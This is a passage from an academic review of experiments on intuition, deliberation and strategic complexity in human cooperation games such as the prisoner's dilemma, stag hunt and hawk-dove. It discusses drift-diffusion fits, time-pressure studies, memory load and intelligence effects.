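| | Chance of cooperating | Average time to cooperate | Average time to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
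| No drift, no bias | 50% | 6.3 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Drift of 0.2, no bias | 73% | 5.8 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| No drift, starting bias of 0.73 | 73% | 3.9 seconds | 7.7 seconds |

A person with a starting bias towards cooperation cooperates quickly and defects slowly, because defecting takes enough evidence to overcome the bias. A drift that is the same in every decision shortens both kinds of decision equally. But if drifts are stronger in easier choices, people choose the more attractive option faster on average even without a starting bias, as in the experiments of Krajbich and colleagues. Researchers therefore have to fit the model to many decisions to attribute fast cooperation to a bias.

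Gallotti and Grujić (2018), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, analysed two repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In Madrid, 169 students played 165 rounds on a grid. In each round, a player made one choice for all eight neighbours. The neighbours stayed the same in the first and last phases and changed every round in the middle one. In Brussels, fixed pairs played 100 rounds. About 60 per cent of choices were cooperative at the start of both experiments. Cooperation then fell to about 20 per cent on the grid and rose to almost 100 per cent in the pairs.

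In the first round, the estimated drift was about zero and the starting bias was slightly towards cooperation, between 0.55 and 0.6. As people gained experience, the drift shifted towards cooperation in pairs and towards defection on the grid. The starting bias moved in the same directions, but on the grid it returned to its original value after each pause between phases. People also became less cautious, which was the main reason they decided faster.

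Gallotti and Grujić treat the starting bias as intuition and the drift as deliberation. They calculate how much cooperation the drift alone would produce and attribute the rest to the bias. If the drift alone would raise cooperation from 50 to 73 per cent and the observed rate is 80, the drift accounts for 23 of the 30 points, or 77 per cent. In the experiments, the drift's share was about half in the first round, though the uncertainty range includes zero. It stayed above 80 per cent from about round 20 on the grid and round 50 in the pairs.

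The cooperative bias returned after a pause, which fits the idea that people bring habits into the laboratory that a few dozen rounds do not erase. However, people also had new neighbours in each phase, which gave them a reason to try cooperating again. Cooperating early in a repeated game can also be worthwhile, so even a calculating player might start that way. The results are therefore better evidence that people learn to defect among defectors than that they would cooperate on impulse in a one-shot game.

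### Giving people a second chance

The two-response method compares two answers from the same person. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) used it in seven studies of dictator, public goods and ultimatum games. People first gave the answer that came to mind, under time pressure and while doing a memory task, then took as long as they liked to give a final answer.

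In the first study, 112 Hungarian students divided 100 points between themselves and a stranger, choosing, for example, between keeping 61 points and keeping 51. Before each choice, they memorised the positions of four crosses in a nine-square grid. They had four seconds to answer, a limit based on how long other people needed just to read the options. After reporting the positions, they saw the same choice again with no time limit. Bago and colleagues excluded the 9.6 per cent of trials in which people answered too late or forgot the pattern.

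| First answer | Final answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 42.8% |
| Generous | Generous | 39.6% |
| Generous | Selfish | 7.6% |
| Selfish | Generous | 8.8% |

*The published shares add up to 98.8 per cent.*

More than four-fifths of final answers were the same as the first answer. About 15 per cent of final selfish choices, and slightly under a fifth of final generous ones, came from people who had changed their minds. Bago and colleagues found the same pattern across their studies and concluded that selfish and generous people differ mostly in their intuitions, not in how much they deliberate.

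The changes also went in both directions at nearly equal rates, so deliberation shifted the average choice by only about one point, towards generosity. An average effect near zero can hide such opposite changes, and neither the social heuristics hypothesis nor the self-control account explains changes in both directions.

People might have repeated their first answer to seem consistent. Bago and colleagues checked this by asking 82 other students for a single answer without a time limit. Their answers were selfish 43.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.4 per cent of final answers in the main study, and the difference was not statistically significant. A more serious problem is that the first answers may not have been intuitive. The students without a time limit took only about 2.5 seconds on average, so a four-second limit put little pressure on anyone, and preventing deliberation depended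 mostly on the memory task. Each person also made eight similar choices after reading the instructions and practising, and may have settled on a policy before the first one, in which case a quick answer would carry out an earlier deliberate decision.

### One process or two

Some psychologists doubt that people have two distinct ways of thinking. A single process of accumulating evidence can produce both fast and slow decisions and, as Krajbich and colleagues point out, can also include a bias. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, accept that researchers should not call a choice intuitive just because it is fast, an error they call the labelling fallacy. But they argue that this criticism applies only to some dual-process theories. In others, a conflict between two initial answers causes deliberation.

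Pennycook and colleagues give the example of a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, in which a description makes one member, Paul, sound like a doctor. Most people say that Paul is a doctor, but they take about five seconds longer than when the numbers and the description agree. Both kinds of theory predict this delay. With a less lopsided group, such as 700 and 300, the delay shrinks for people who follow the description, while people who follow the numbers take as long as before. Pennycook and colleagues infer that noticing a conflict and overriding a tempting answer are separate stages. They concede that a single-process model might explain part of this pattern.

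Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, reject the division between intuition and deliberation because nobody has shown that the features attributed to each occur together. For example, an experienced driver changes gear on purpose but with little effort. Evans and Stanovich reply that one defining property is enough to separate the two. That protects the theory but not every experiment, because if the features don't always occur together, a time limit may make a decision quicker without making it automatic in any other sense.

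Wim De Neys, one of the researchers behind the two-response studies, and others have proposed hybrid models in which intuition produces several answers of different strengths. The strongest becomes the first answer, and people are more likely to deliberate when two are almost equally strong. This would explain why close choices are slow and why most people keep their first answer. The models also don't assume that intuition and deliberation must lead to opposite choices.

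Much of this dispute does not affect the game models, because their low-effort and high-effort ways of deciding could be two points on a scale, as Bear and colleagues allow. A theorist could replace the choice between intuition and deliberation with a choice of how much evidence to collect. The starting bias would then reflect how often cooperation has benefited the player in the past, and the distance between the boundaries would reflect how much time the player is willing to take.

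Hybrid models do make a different prediction about when players deliberate. In Bear and Rand's model, players deliberate whenever the cost is low enough, even if their intuition is clear. In a hybrid model, they would deliberate mainly in doubtful cases, where what they learn is more likely to change their choice. A game theorist could represent this by letting the threshold *T* rise when cues about which game is being played conflict.

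The variety of first answers is harder to reconcile with Bear and Rand's evolutionary model, in which selection usually leaves a population with a single impulse. Bago and colleagues' students were almost evenly divided in their first answers. This split could still arise if the students grew up in different social environments, because the model favours intuitive defection where few encounters are repeated and intuitive cooperation where many are.

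## Time-pressure and load experiments in other games

If people's first impulses are habits from daily life, those habits should appear in any game that resembles a familiar situation, and they need not always be generous. Capraro turned this idea into a general rule for one-shot games, in which people who rely on intuition play an equilibrium of the everyday version of the game and people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the actual game. Experiments with stag hunts, hawk-dove games and altered social dilemmas test whether intuition favours the same kind of act in every game.

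### The everyday version of a game

Capraro builds the everyday version in two steps. The first replaces the laboratory game with a similar one whose outcomes rank in the same order, though the amounts may differ and outcomes that tied in the laboratory need not tie in daily life. For example, an experimenter may set the benefit of cooperation at twice its cost, while a participant from a very cooperative society thinks of a dilemma in which the benefit is ten times the cost.

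The second step lets the players meet again. After each round, everyone who makes decisions in the game votes on whether to play another, and the game continues only if all vote yes. Players value a payoff in the next round at a fraction θ of the same payoff now.

In the prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, two players can cooperate in every round and vote to continue only if the other cooperated. Each then earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − θ) in total. A player who defects earns 4 once, and the partner leaves. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting if θ is at least one quarter, which is the same threshold, *c*/*b*, as in Bear and Rand's model. The everyday version has a cooperative equilibrium that the one-shot game lacks, but it also has an uncooperative one, so the rule implies only that people who rely on intuition will cooperate at least as often as people who deliberate.

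The same reasoning gives predictions for other games, which Capraro compares with published experiments:

| Game | What repetition changes | Predicted effect of relying on intuition | Evidence in Capraro's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Nothing, because only the dictator votes | None | No average effect |
| Ultimatum game | Responders can hold out for better offers | Higher offers and more rejections of low ones, or no change | Agrees |
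| Trust game | Senders can leave a partner who keeps the money | More money sent and returned, or no change | Mixed for returning, mostly opposite or no effect for sending |
| Lying that harms another player | The victim can leave | More honesty, or no change | No average effect |
| Lying that harms no other player | Nothing | None | Deliberation increases honesty |

Capraro considers the last row the rule's greatest limitation. The trust game is another problem, since four experiments found that intuition reduced the amount senders risked and only one found an increase. Three of the four used depletion, which may also make people prefer immediate rewards. Since senders profit only if the partner returns money later, Capraro suggests that impatience may explain why they risked less.

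The agreement in the other rows is weaker support than it looks, because most of the predictions allow for no change and only an effect in the opposite direction would contradict them. In the dictator game, the rule correctly predicts that intuition makes no difference but wrongly predicts that nobody gives. Capraro addresses this by assuming that some people care about others whether they decide intuitively or deliberately.

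### Stag hunts under time pressure and delay

Both versions of the stag hunt have a stag equilibrium and a hare equilibrium, so Capraro's rule alone makes no prediction. But repetition makes hunting stag less risky. A hunter who tries stag in the first round and then copies the other hunter's last choice loses only the first round's payoff against someone who always hunts hare.

With payoffs of 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, trying stag is worthwhile if the probability that the other hunter does the same is at least

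3(1 − θ)/(4 − 3θ).

This is 0.75 in a one-shot game (θ = 0) but only 0.23 at θ = 0.9. The strategy that starts with stag is risk-dominant once θ exceeds two thirds. If people bring a habit from long relationships into the laboratory, those who rely on intuition should hunt stag more often.

Belloc and colleagues had 185 students in Rome play four one-shot stag hunts, each with a different partner, and showed them the results only at the end. Students under time pressure had 10 seconds for each decision. They took 8.6 seconds on average and chose stag 62.85 per cent of the time. Students without a limit took 16.7 seconds on average and chose stag 52.32 per cent of the time.

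The figure for hurried students leaves out 29 late decisions, about 8 per cent of the total under pressure. Even if all 29 had been for hare, hurried students would have chosen stag 57.7 per cent of the time, so the omission cannot explain the whole difference. But the estimate is imprecise, at 10.5 percentage points with a standard error of 5.3 after allowing for each student making four decisions. Belloc and colleagues also gave everyone in a session the same condition and ran only four sessions per condition, so one unusual session could have affected the result.

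Hunting stag was more cooperative but not necessarily more profitable. If 63 per cent of players hunt stag in a game with the payoffs above, a stag hunter earns 2.5 on average and a hare hunter earns 3.

Belloc and colleagues conclude that, if the social heuristics hypothesis is correct, hunting stag must be the usual convention in daily life. They infer this convention from their result, so the result cannot confirm the hypothesis. More independent support comes from an earlier working paper by Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues, in which less experienced participants largely accounted for the effect, as the hypothesis implies.

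The result differs from Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, in which promoting intuition had almost no effect in games where cooperating can be in a player's self-interest. Belloc and colleagues suggest that the results differ because players in most of the earlier games could respond to what others had done, so cooperating depended less on trusting a stranger.

Making people wait, the opposite of time pressure, did not by itself reduce cooperation in one preregistered online experiment. Di Paolo's *Essays on Experimental Methods Applied to Different Environments* reports the results for 902 Americans. Participants with no time requirement chose stag, the cooperative option, 70.3 per cent of the time. Those who had to wait 40 seconds before each choice did so 71.9 per cent of the time. Those who had to wait and also write down a reason did so 66.7 per cent of the time, only 3.6 points less than participants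 with no requirement.

Waiting did make people respond more to the payoffs. The four games differed in the basin of attraction of stag, the range of beliefs for which hunting stag pays. Rates calculated from Di Paolo's regression show the difference:

| Condition | Stag choices when the basin is one eighth | Stag choices when the basin is three eighths |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 67% | 74% |
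| Wait 40 seconds | 65% | 79% |
| Wait and write a reason | 59% | 74% |

In the game with the smallest basin of attraction for stag, a hunter needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will hunt stag before choosing it. People who wrote a reason were the least willing to take that risk. They also expected fewer others to hunt stag, and were more likely than people who only waited to correctly identify hare as the safer option. Writing a reason may therefore draw attention to what could go wrong, an effect distinct from that of thinking for longer.

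In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026) cite an unpublished 2025 manuscript by Bilancini, Boncinelli and Di Paolo on an online stag hunt. They interpret it, together with the experiment in Rome, as evidence that people who deliberate less take more risks and pay less attention to payoffs. Both experiments fit the social heuristics hypothesis's prediction that deliberation adapts choices to the game. The evidence that people hunt stag on impulse comes mainly from the smaller experiment.

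### Hostility in the hawk-dove game

In the hawk-dove game, two players compete for a resource. A hawk takes it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight at a cost greater than its value. Bilancini and colleagues gave each player 160 points and set the value of the resource at 120. When a fight costs 240 points in total, a player earns:

| Player's own choice | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
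|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 100 | 280 |
| Dove | 160 | 220 |

Each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other, so the game has two pure equilibria, each with one hawk and one dove, and a third in which both players choose at random. A player who cares only about money should choose hawk if the chance of meeting another hawk is below the value of the resource divided by the cost of a fight, which is one half in the table.

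Peace is possible when the game is repeated. If we leave out the starting points, two doves earn 60 each per round, while a hawk who takes everything earns 120 once and then loses the partner, so sharing is the better plan if θ is at least one half. The everyday version also keeps its unequal equilibria, so Capraro's rule still allows for more hostility under time pressure. But a habit of cooperating in lasting relationships, like the one invoked in Capraro's rule to explain generosity in the prisoner's dilemma, would make hurried people more peaceful.

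Bilancini and colleagues tested this with 1,120 adults in the United Kingdom, who each played once. The researchers randomly assigned 280 people to each of four conditions, and within each condition 40 people to each of seven fight costs, from 136 to 440 points. All participants had to answer questions about the game correctly before playing:

| Condition | Average decision time | Chose hawk | Chose the best reply to their own beliefs |
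|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 15.1 seconds | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| Decide within 10 seconds | 7.1 seconds | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Wait 60 seconds | 80.8 seconds | 23.9% | 35.0% |
| Wait 60 seconds and write a reason | 89.6 seconds | 22.1% | 37.5% |

Time pressure raised hostile choices by 9.6 percentage points compared with no time limit (p = 0.017). Waiting and writing a reason lowered them by 8.6 points (p = 0.021). Waiting alone lowered them by 6.8 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.072). The two delay conditions did not differ reliably.

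The time-pressure result depends on people who missed the deadline. Fifty of the 280 did, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded them. Their regression implies that about 35 per cent of the people who answered in time chose hawk, so about two thirds of the late ones must have chosen it. In the registered replication of the public goods experiment, by contrast, an effect appeared only after the researchers excluded late answers.

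Bilancini and colleagues argue that the people who struggled to meet the time limit felt the most pressure. That may be true, and keeping everyone in the analysis preserves the random assignment. But participants who ran late also saw a screen that urged them to hurry and showed their extra time in a red box. The warning may have annoyed or alarmed them, so the experiment may have measured their reaction to being rushed rather than their first impulse. The evidence that delay reduces hostility does not have this problem.

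Participants then guessed how many others had chosen hawk. People without a time limit expected about 45 per cent and people under time pressure about 51 per cent, both well above the true rates. Expecting more hawks gives a player more reason to play dove, yet hurried people played hawk more often, so their hostility can't be explained as a profitable response to their beliefs.

Fewer than four in ten people in any condition chose the best reply to their own guess about how others would play, though tossing a coin would have been right about half the time. One possible reason is that people assume others choose as they do. A peaceful player who expects few hawks would earn more by playing hawk. In the two delay conditions combined, 36.3 per cent chose the best reply, compared with 30.5 per cent in the other two (p = 0.043). People who waited also lost less when they chose wrongly, averaging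 29.7 points rather than 35.0. The gain is modest, and Bilancini and colleagues did not preregister this analysis.

Deliberation led people to reply better to their beliefs, but not to what their opponents actually did. Only 24 per cent of opponents played hawk, and at that rate hawk earns more than dove at all seven fight costs. Deliberation therefore moved people away from the more profitable choice, whereas the social heuristics hypothesis predicts that it moves them towards it. Many probably chose dove because they overestimated the danger of a fight. The self-control account fits the direction of the effect, but the experiment does not show whether people who waited were being considerate or cautious.

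Ordali and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were also more hostile in this game after a long period of demanding self-control. Bilancini and colleagues warn that mental fatigue may make choices noisier without making them more intuitive, which is one reason they used time limits instead.

### Giving, taking and punishing

Small changes to a social dilemma can also change the effect of deliberation. Economists call the usual public goods game a provision dilemma, because players build the fund from their own money. In a maintenance dilemma, the money starts in the fund and people decide how much to take out. Suppose four players have $4 each in a fund that the experimenter will double. If the others take nothing, a player who also takes nothing ends with $8, and one who takes $4 ends with $10. A player in the provision dilemma would end with the same amounts by contributing $4 or keeping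 it when the others contribute everything.

In 2021, Isler and colleagues reported that time limits had different effects in maintenance and provision dilemmas. In the maintenance dilemma, people cooperated more when they deliberated than when they had to decide quickly, as the self-control account predicts. In the provision dilemma, deliberation tended to increase the number of people who contributed nothing, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts.

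Capraro's rule cannot explain the maintenance result. The rule requires the everyday version of a game to rank the outcomes as the laboratory game does, so it is a repeated social dilemma for both games, and intuition should never reduce cooperation. Habits could still differ if they depend on the type of action. Someone may have learned to give when others give but not to hold back from a shared stock, where taking is harder to notice. Bear and colleagues' dual-process attender, whose intuition responds to cues about the game, could therefore behave differently in the two dilemmas.

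Isler and co-workers favor an explanation based on strong reciprocity, which here means a willingness to cooperate if others do. They found that people's preferences for matching others' cooperation and their beliefs about how much others would cooperate together explained the amount of cooperation in both dilemmas. On this view, neither account of intuition describes people in general.

In Rand and Kraft-Todd's game with a multiplier of six, where players profit from contributing, deliberation did not reduce contributions. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the self-control account, because these players do not have to resist a selfish impulse. An ineffective time limit would also produce the same result.

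Their other test is more informative. Time pressure increased contributions mainly among people who trusted those they dealt with in daily life and had little experience of such experiments. Capraro cites this study and his own experiment with Cococcioni as evidence that cooperative intuitions depend on how cooperative a person's society is. If everyone were selfish on impulse, time pressure should not make trusting people contribute more.

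In a 2014 experiment, Cone and Rand described the public goods game to some participants as a competition. Time pressure raised contributions under this description but not under the usual cooperative one. If hurried people merely followed the norm that the description suggested, the competitive description should have made them more selfish. Cone and Rand propose that the unusual description made the game feel new to experienced participants, so they returned to their everyday habits. That would explain both results, but the experiment did not measure how new the game felt.

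In 2021, Mieth, Buchner and Bell used memory load instead of a time limit. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma and could then pay to punish the other player. Some had to classify a series of tones at the same time. These participants cooperated less and were less likely to punish a partner who had defected while they cooperated. They were also more inclined to punish regardless of what the partner had done.

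The drop in cooperation fits the self-control account, but the punishment option allows another explanation. A player who expects punishment may cooperate to avoid it, and someone occupied with a second task may not think that far ahead. Deliberation could then lead self-interested players to cooperate more, as it does with dual-process defectors in repeated games. The more indiscriminate punishment fits neither explanation and suggests that the second task made choices less purposeful.

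### Whether one impulse explains the results

The experiments do not point to a single kind of intuitive act:

| Game | With less deliberation, people were more likely to | Social heuristics hypothesis | Self-control account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag | Fits if stag is the everyday habit | Does not fit |
| Hawk-dove | Play hawk | Does not fit | Fits |
| Building a public good | Contribute something | Fits | Does not fit |
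| Maintaining a public good | Take money out | Does not fit | Fits |
| Public good described as a competition | Contribute | Fits | Does not fit |
| Prisoner's dilemma with punishment | Defect | Does not fit | Fits |

Capraro's 2024 account of intuitive self-preservation does not explain the pattern either. Someone who avoids harm and dislikes having less than others should hunt hare, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing while the other hunter gets a hare. In the hawk-dove game the two motives conflict, since playing dove avoids a fight but may leave the player with less than an opponent who plays hawk.

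Stag and hawk both offer the largest possible payoff at the risk of a poor one. Bilancini and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people took more risks under time pressure when choosing between gains. Hurried people may therefore notice the largest prize and think less about what happens if the other player makes the wrong choice. Rubinstein's finding that players were quicker to choose the action with the larger prize fits this idea.

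In the hawk-dove game, the largest prize also stays at 280 points however much a fight costs, so someone who looks only at that prize should ignore the cost. The researchers' regressions imply that the share of hawks among hurried people stayed at 35 to 36 per cent from the lowest cost to the highest, while among people who had to wait it fell from about 31 to 17 per cent. The difference between the two slopes is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly too small to be statistically significant.

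But attraction to the largest prize cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, hurried people would defect more in a prisoner's dilemma, where the largest payoff goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, they cooperated more. Experimenters cannot make hare the largest prize in a stag hunt, because hunting stag together would no longer be an equilibrium. They could instead raise the payoffs for both hare and hunting stag together, by amounts that keep the basin of attraction the same. If hurried people then choose stag more often, the size of the prize attracts them. Otherwise, a habit of cooperating is the better explanation.

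## Experiments on how complex a strategy people will use

Time limits change how long people have to decide, but not how demanding a strategy is to follow. Models with a complexity cost assume that people find a demanding strategy burdensome in itself and will give up some money to avoid it. Experimenters can test this by asking how much people would pay to avoid following a rule, or by making a strategy harder to follow and seeing whether people stop using it.

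### Paying to avoid a rule

Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, had 275 people, mostly undergraduates in Santa Barbara, follow the rules of simple machines by hand. Everyone tried 14 rules, such as typing one letter until a certain letter appeared and then switching to another. For each rule, the person typed a letter, the computer responded with one of two letters chosen at random, and this continued for 20 turns. If we read the letters as "cooperate" and "defect", one rule is the grim trigger and another is tit-for-tat.

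Each person then stated the smallest payment they would accept to use each rule again, instead of a trivial rule that paid $2 for typing the same letter repeatedly. The computer drew an amount between $2 and $6. If it was at least the stated minimum, the person got the harder rule and that amount. Otherwise, they got the trivial rule and $2. People did best by stating their true minimum, because it determined only which rule they got, not how much it paid. Someone who stated $2.90 was willing to give up as much as 90 cents to avoid using the rule for ten more tasks of 20 turns each, or 200 choices.

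| Rule | States | Average price | Average time for 20 turns | People who made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | $0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | $1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
| Switch after three defections, return after one cooperation | 4 | $1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
| Four-state rule with no shortcut | 4 | $1.73 | 74 seconds | 16% |
| Tit-for-tat in a needlessly long wording | 4 | $1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |

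Each extra state added about 24 cents to the price people stated. Each extra transition, an event that the person has to watch for and respond to, added about 12 cents. People stated lower prices for rules that ended in an absorbing state, which no event leads out of, because they could then stop paying attention. In those rules, an extra state added only about 10 cents. People who made at most one mistake stated lower prices but followed the same pattern, so they seem to have been avoiding effort and not just the risk of losing their payment.

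These results support Rubinstein's assumption that states are costly, but the number of states leaves much of the cost unexplained. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both have two states, yet people paid 31 cents more to avoid tit-for-tat than to avoid grim trigger. The rule that switches after three defections needs four states as a simple machine, but people paid to avoid it as if it had about two, probably because they just counted to three. People also paid to avoid transitions, which supports Banks and Sundaram's version of the theory, in which transitions are costly.

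People were bad at simplifying rules. The last rule in the table prescribes exactly the same responses as tit-for-tat, but people paid almost 80 cents more to avoid it than to avoid tit-for-tat. The players in Rubinstein's model would shorten it immediately. His unravelling argument requires players to discard an unused punishment state, and people who overlook a duplicate in a written rule may also fail to do that, although an unused state is a different kind of redundancy.

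Oprea also asked some people to work out a rule's last response to a sequence of letters without typing the earlier responses. This raised the price by about 30 cents, so predicting what another player's strategy will do may be harder than following one's own. Hiding all but the latest letter and response made no difference to the price.

Rules become easier to follow with practice. After repeating one of the two most expensive rules ten times, people took two thirds of their initial time. Among those who had made almost no mistakes at the start, the price fell by 48 cents, about as much as it falls when a rule has two fewer states. But when Oprea replaced the letters and kept the rule's structure, the price was only 25 cents lower than before practice, and nearly all of the time saving disappeared. Someone who has returned favours for years may find tit-for-tat almost effortless among friends,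 and still have to learn it again with unfamiliar buttons and payoffs.

### How the price compares with the stakes

To judge whether the effort of using a complex strategy could change behaviour, we need a game with known payoffs. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 214 people in Heidelberg play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two cooperators earned 48 units each and two defectors earned 25 each. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. Each unit was worth 0.4 euro cents, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.75.

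A price of $1.00 for 200 choices is half a cent per choice, or about 1.1 units at the 2019 exchange rate. That is 5 per cent of the 23 units that two players gain per round by cooperating instead of defecting. This gain was 2 in van Veelen and Garcia's simulations, so the same proportion would be a complexity cost of 0.1, which almost eliminated cooperation in the infinitely repeated game.

In the laboratory, however, cooperation does not have to spread from a single newcomer among defectors. If a share *x* of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns 20*x* − 3.25 units more per round than always defect in the Heidelberg game. Tit-for-tat is then the better choice if *x* exceeds 16 per cent, or 22 per cent with a complexity cost of 1.1 units. It remains risk-dominant with this cost, which should therefore not stop people who expect a fair amount of cooperation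 from playing it.

The cost matters more once nearly everyone cooperates. A player who drops tit-for-tat's punishing state and always cooperates saves 1.1 units per round but loses 9.75 against a partner who always defects. The punishing state is therefore worth keeping only if more than about 11 per cent of partners always defect. If fewer do, the unravelling Rubinstein described can begin.

Half a cent is only a rough guide. Because the letters were random, a person following tit-for-tat had to change state in about half the turns. If the effort lies in changing state, as in Ho's alternative penalty, the figure overstates the effort of steady cooperation, which requires no changes. It understates the effort of the grim trigger, because random letters soon sent people to its absorbing state, where they no longer had to pay attention, whereas someone with a cooperative partner has to stay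 alert in every round.

### The strategies people choose

If complexity is a burden, simple strategies should be common in repeated dilemmas. Researchers estimate which strategies people use by listing candidates and finding the mixture that best explains the observed choices. According to Oprea, a 2018 review by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette shows that always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which have at most two states each, account for more than 70 per cent of strategies in most studies.

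People use more complex strategies when they benefit from them. In experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, so a strategy that retaliated at once could accidentally start a cycle of retaliation. Most players then used strategies more complex than tit-for-tat, such as waiting for a second or third defection before retaliating. Few did so when choices were never reversed. An extra state in a strategy costs only about a tenth of a cent per choice, so people probably avoid it in games without reversals because it would gain them nothing.

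Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021) reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. When the game was likely to last longer, there were fewer defectors, but each type's play changed little. People seem to choose from a small set of strategies rather than build a new one for each game. This is consistent with a complexity cost, but also with habit or a failure to think of more elaborate strategies.

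A more direct test is to change a strategy's complexity without changing its benefits. *Strategic complexity and cooperation* (Jones, 2014) did this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end by making the cooperative or the uncooperative action depend on a state. Suppose one button always defects, while the cooperating button alternates between two others. Always-defect still needs one state, but always-cooperate now needs two and tit-for-tat needs four. Jones found that when cooperative strategies became more complex, people were less likely to use them and more likely to use a simpler selfish one.

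This is good evidence that complexity can reduce cooperation. It does not show that people were avoiding effort, because a complicated way of cooperating also makes mistakes more likely. A player who expects a partner to press the wrong button has less reason to cooperate, even if that player finds the rule easy to follow.

People use more complex rules in a task without other players when they no longer have to keep track of past events. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (2022), Banovetz and Oprea had people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. Most used rules with fewer states than the best one, but they switched to the best rule when the computer kept track of past events for them. They had therefore been able to find the best rule, but the work of keeping track had held them back.

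In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) let people program a complete strategy that then made their choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People learned to cooperate more when they could adjust the program for free than when each adjustment cost money. Since the program kept track of past moves, this result concerns the cost of finding a good strategy, which Rubinstein's model leaves out.

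### Memory tasks during repeated games

A second task that occupies memory should push people towards simpler strategies. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma either without interruption or with a turn of the card game Memory after each round. Without interruption, most students used Pavlovian strategies, which repeat a move that has just paid well and otherwise switch. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection.

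More students used generous tit-for-tat when they played the card game Memory between rounds of the dilemma. Those who kept to Pavlovian strategies earned more in the dilemma but did worse at Memory, so the two tasks seem to have competed for the same capacity. Counting states would not predict the switch, because the basic Pavlovian strategy and tit-for-tat each need two. But a Pavlovian player has to combine both players' last moves, while a tit-for-tat player needs only the partner's.

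*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports three experiments in which people used their strategies less well when a second task made them keep replacing what they held in memory, but not when they only had to retain it. This agrees with Oprea's finding that hiding the earlier letters did not raise the price of a rule. Keeping track of a changing situation seems to be harder than remembering a fixed one.

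Duffy and Smith (2013), in *Cognitive load in the multi-player prisoner's dilemma game*, nevertheless found that merely having to remember a number affected how people played. Their 48 students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. A player always earned 20 points more by defecting than by cooperating, but each player earned 80 points if all four cooperated and only 40 if all four defected. Before each choice, the students memorised a two- or seven-digit number, and they received their earnings for the round only if they recalled it afterwards.

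| Rounds | Cooperation with two digits to remember | Cooperation with seven digits to remember |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 45.2% | 38.9% |
| 26–30 | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| All 30 | 41.2% | 38.3% |

Students with the lighter load cooperated somewhat more while many rounds remained, and much less at the end, when defecting put little future cooperation at risk. Deliberation thus had opposite effects at different stages, as it does for players in Bear and colleagues' models who adapt their choices to the game. The result is also consistent with the idea that people may cooperate in a game of known length because planning a last-minute defection takes too much memory.

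Duffy and Smith also report that students with the lighter load were more likely to cooperate if more of the others had cooperated in the previous round, while those with the heavier load showed no such pattern. The two estimates differ by less than two standard errors, so this contrast is suggestive at best. The experiment had only 12 groups, and members of each group influenced one another, so even the clearer change in the final rounds needs replication. Students with seven digits also failed to recall about a fifth of their numbers and so expected to earn less, but Duffy and Smith found no link between recall and cooperation.

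Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, varied how much people could remember in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that cooperation was highest when memory was limited. In theory, more memory can help a player sustain cooperation, but it can also help them find a profitable moment to defect.

### Intelligence and mistakes

People with higher scores on reasoning and memory tests set lower prices on Oprea's rules. If complexity discourages cooperation, they should also cooperate more in repeated games. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, separated people into groups by intelligence. Cooperation rates were similar at first, then rose to almost 100 per cent in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others.

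The Heidelberg experiment added mixed groups. Participants first solved visual puzzles from a standard reasoning test, and two days later played up to 42 repeated games, each with a new partner. They did not know how the experimenters had formed the groups. Over the first 20 games, cooperation was about 10 per cent higher in the high-scoring groups than in the mixed groups, and about 22 per cent lower in the low-scoring groups than in the mixed groups. The mixed groups later caught up with the high-scoring ones, but the low-scoring groups stayed behind. Test scores did not predict anyone's first move, so the gap came from what people learned during play rather than from a more generous first impulse.

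More intelligent players might think of better strategies or follow the same strategies more reliably. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) compared the prisoner's dilemma with other repeated games, including a stag hunt. Intelligence had a strong effect in games where breaking an agreement brought a gain in the current round but a loss later, which is not the case in a stag hunt. This suggests that intelligence mainly helps people stick to a rule.

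Proto and colleagues treat limited ability as a source of errors, such as failing to switch to the right state after seeing the partner's move. They estimate that error rates average between 2 and 10 per cent and are higher in early games. Their model predicts that players will adopt harsher strategies when errors are common. Consistent with this, high scorers were less likely to cooperate after a partner's unprovoked defection in mixed groups than in groups made up only of high scorers.

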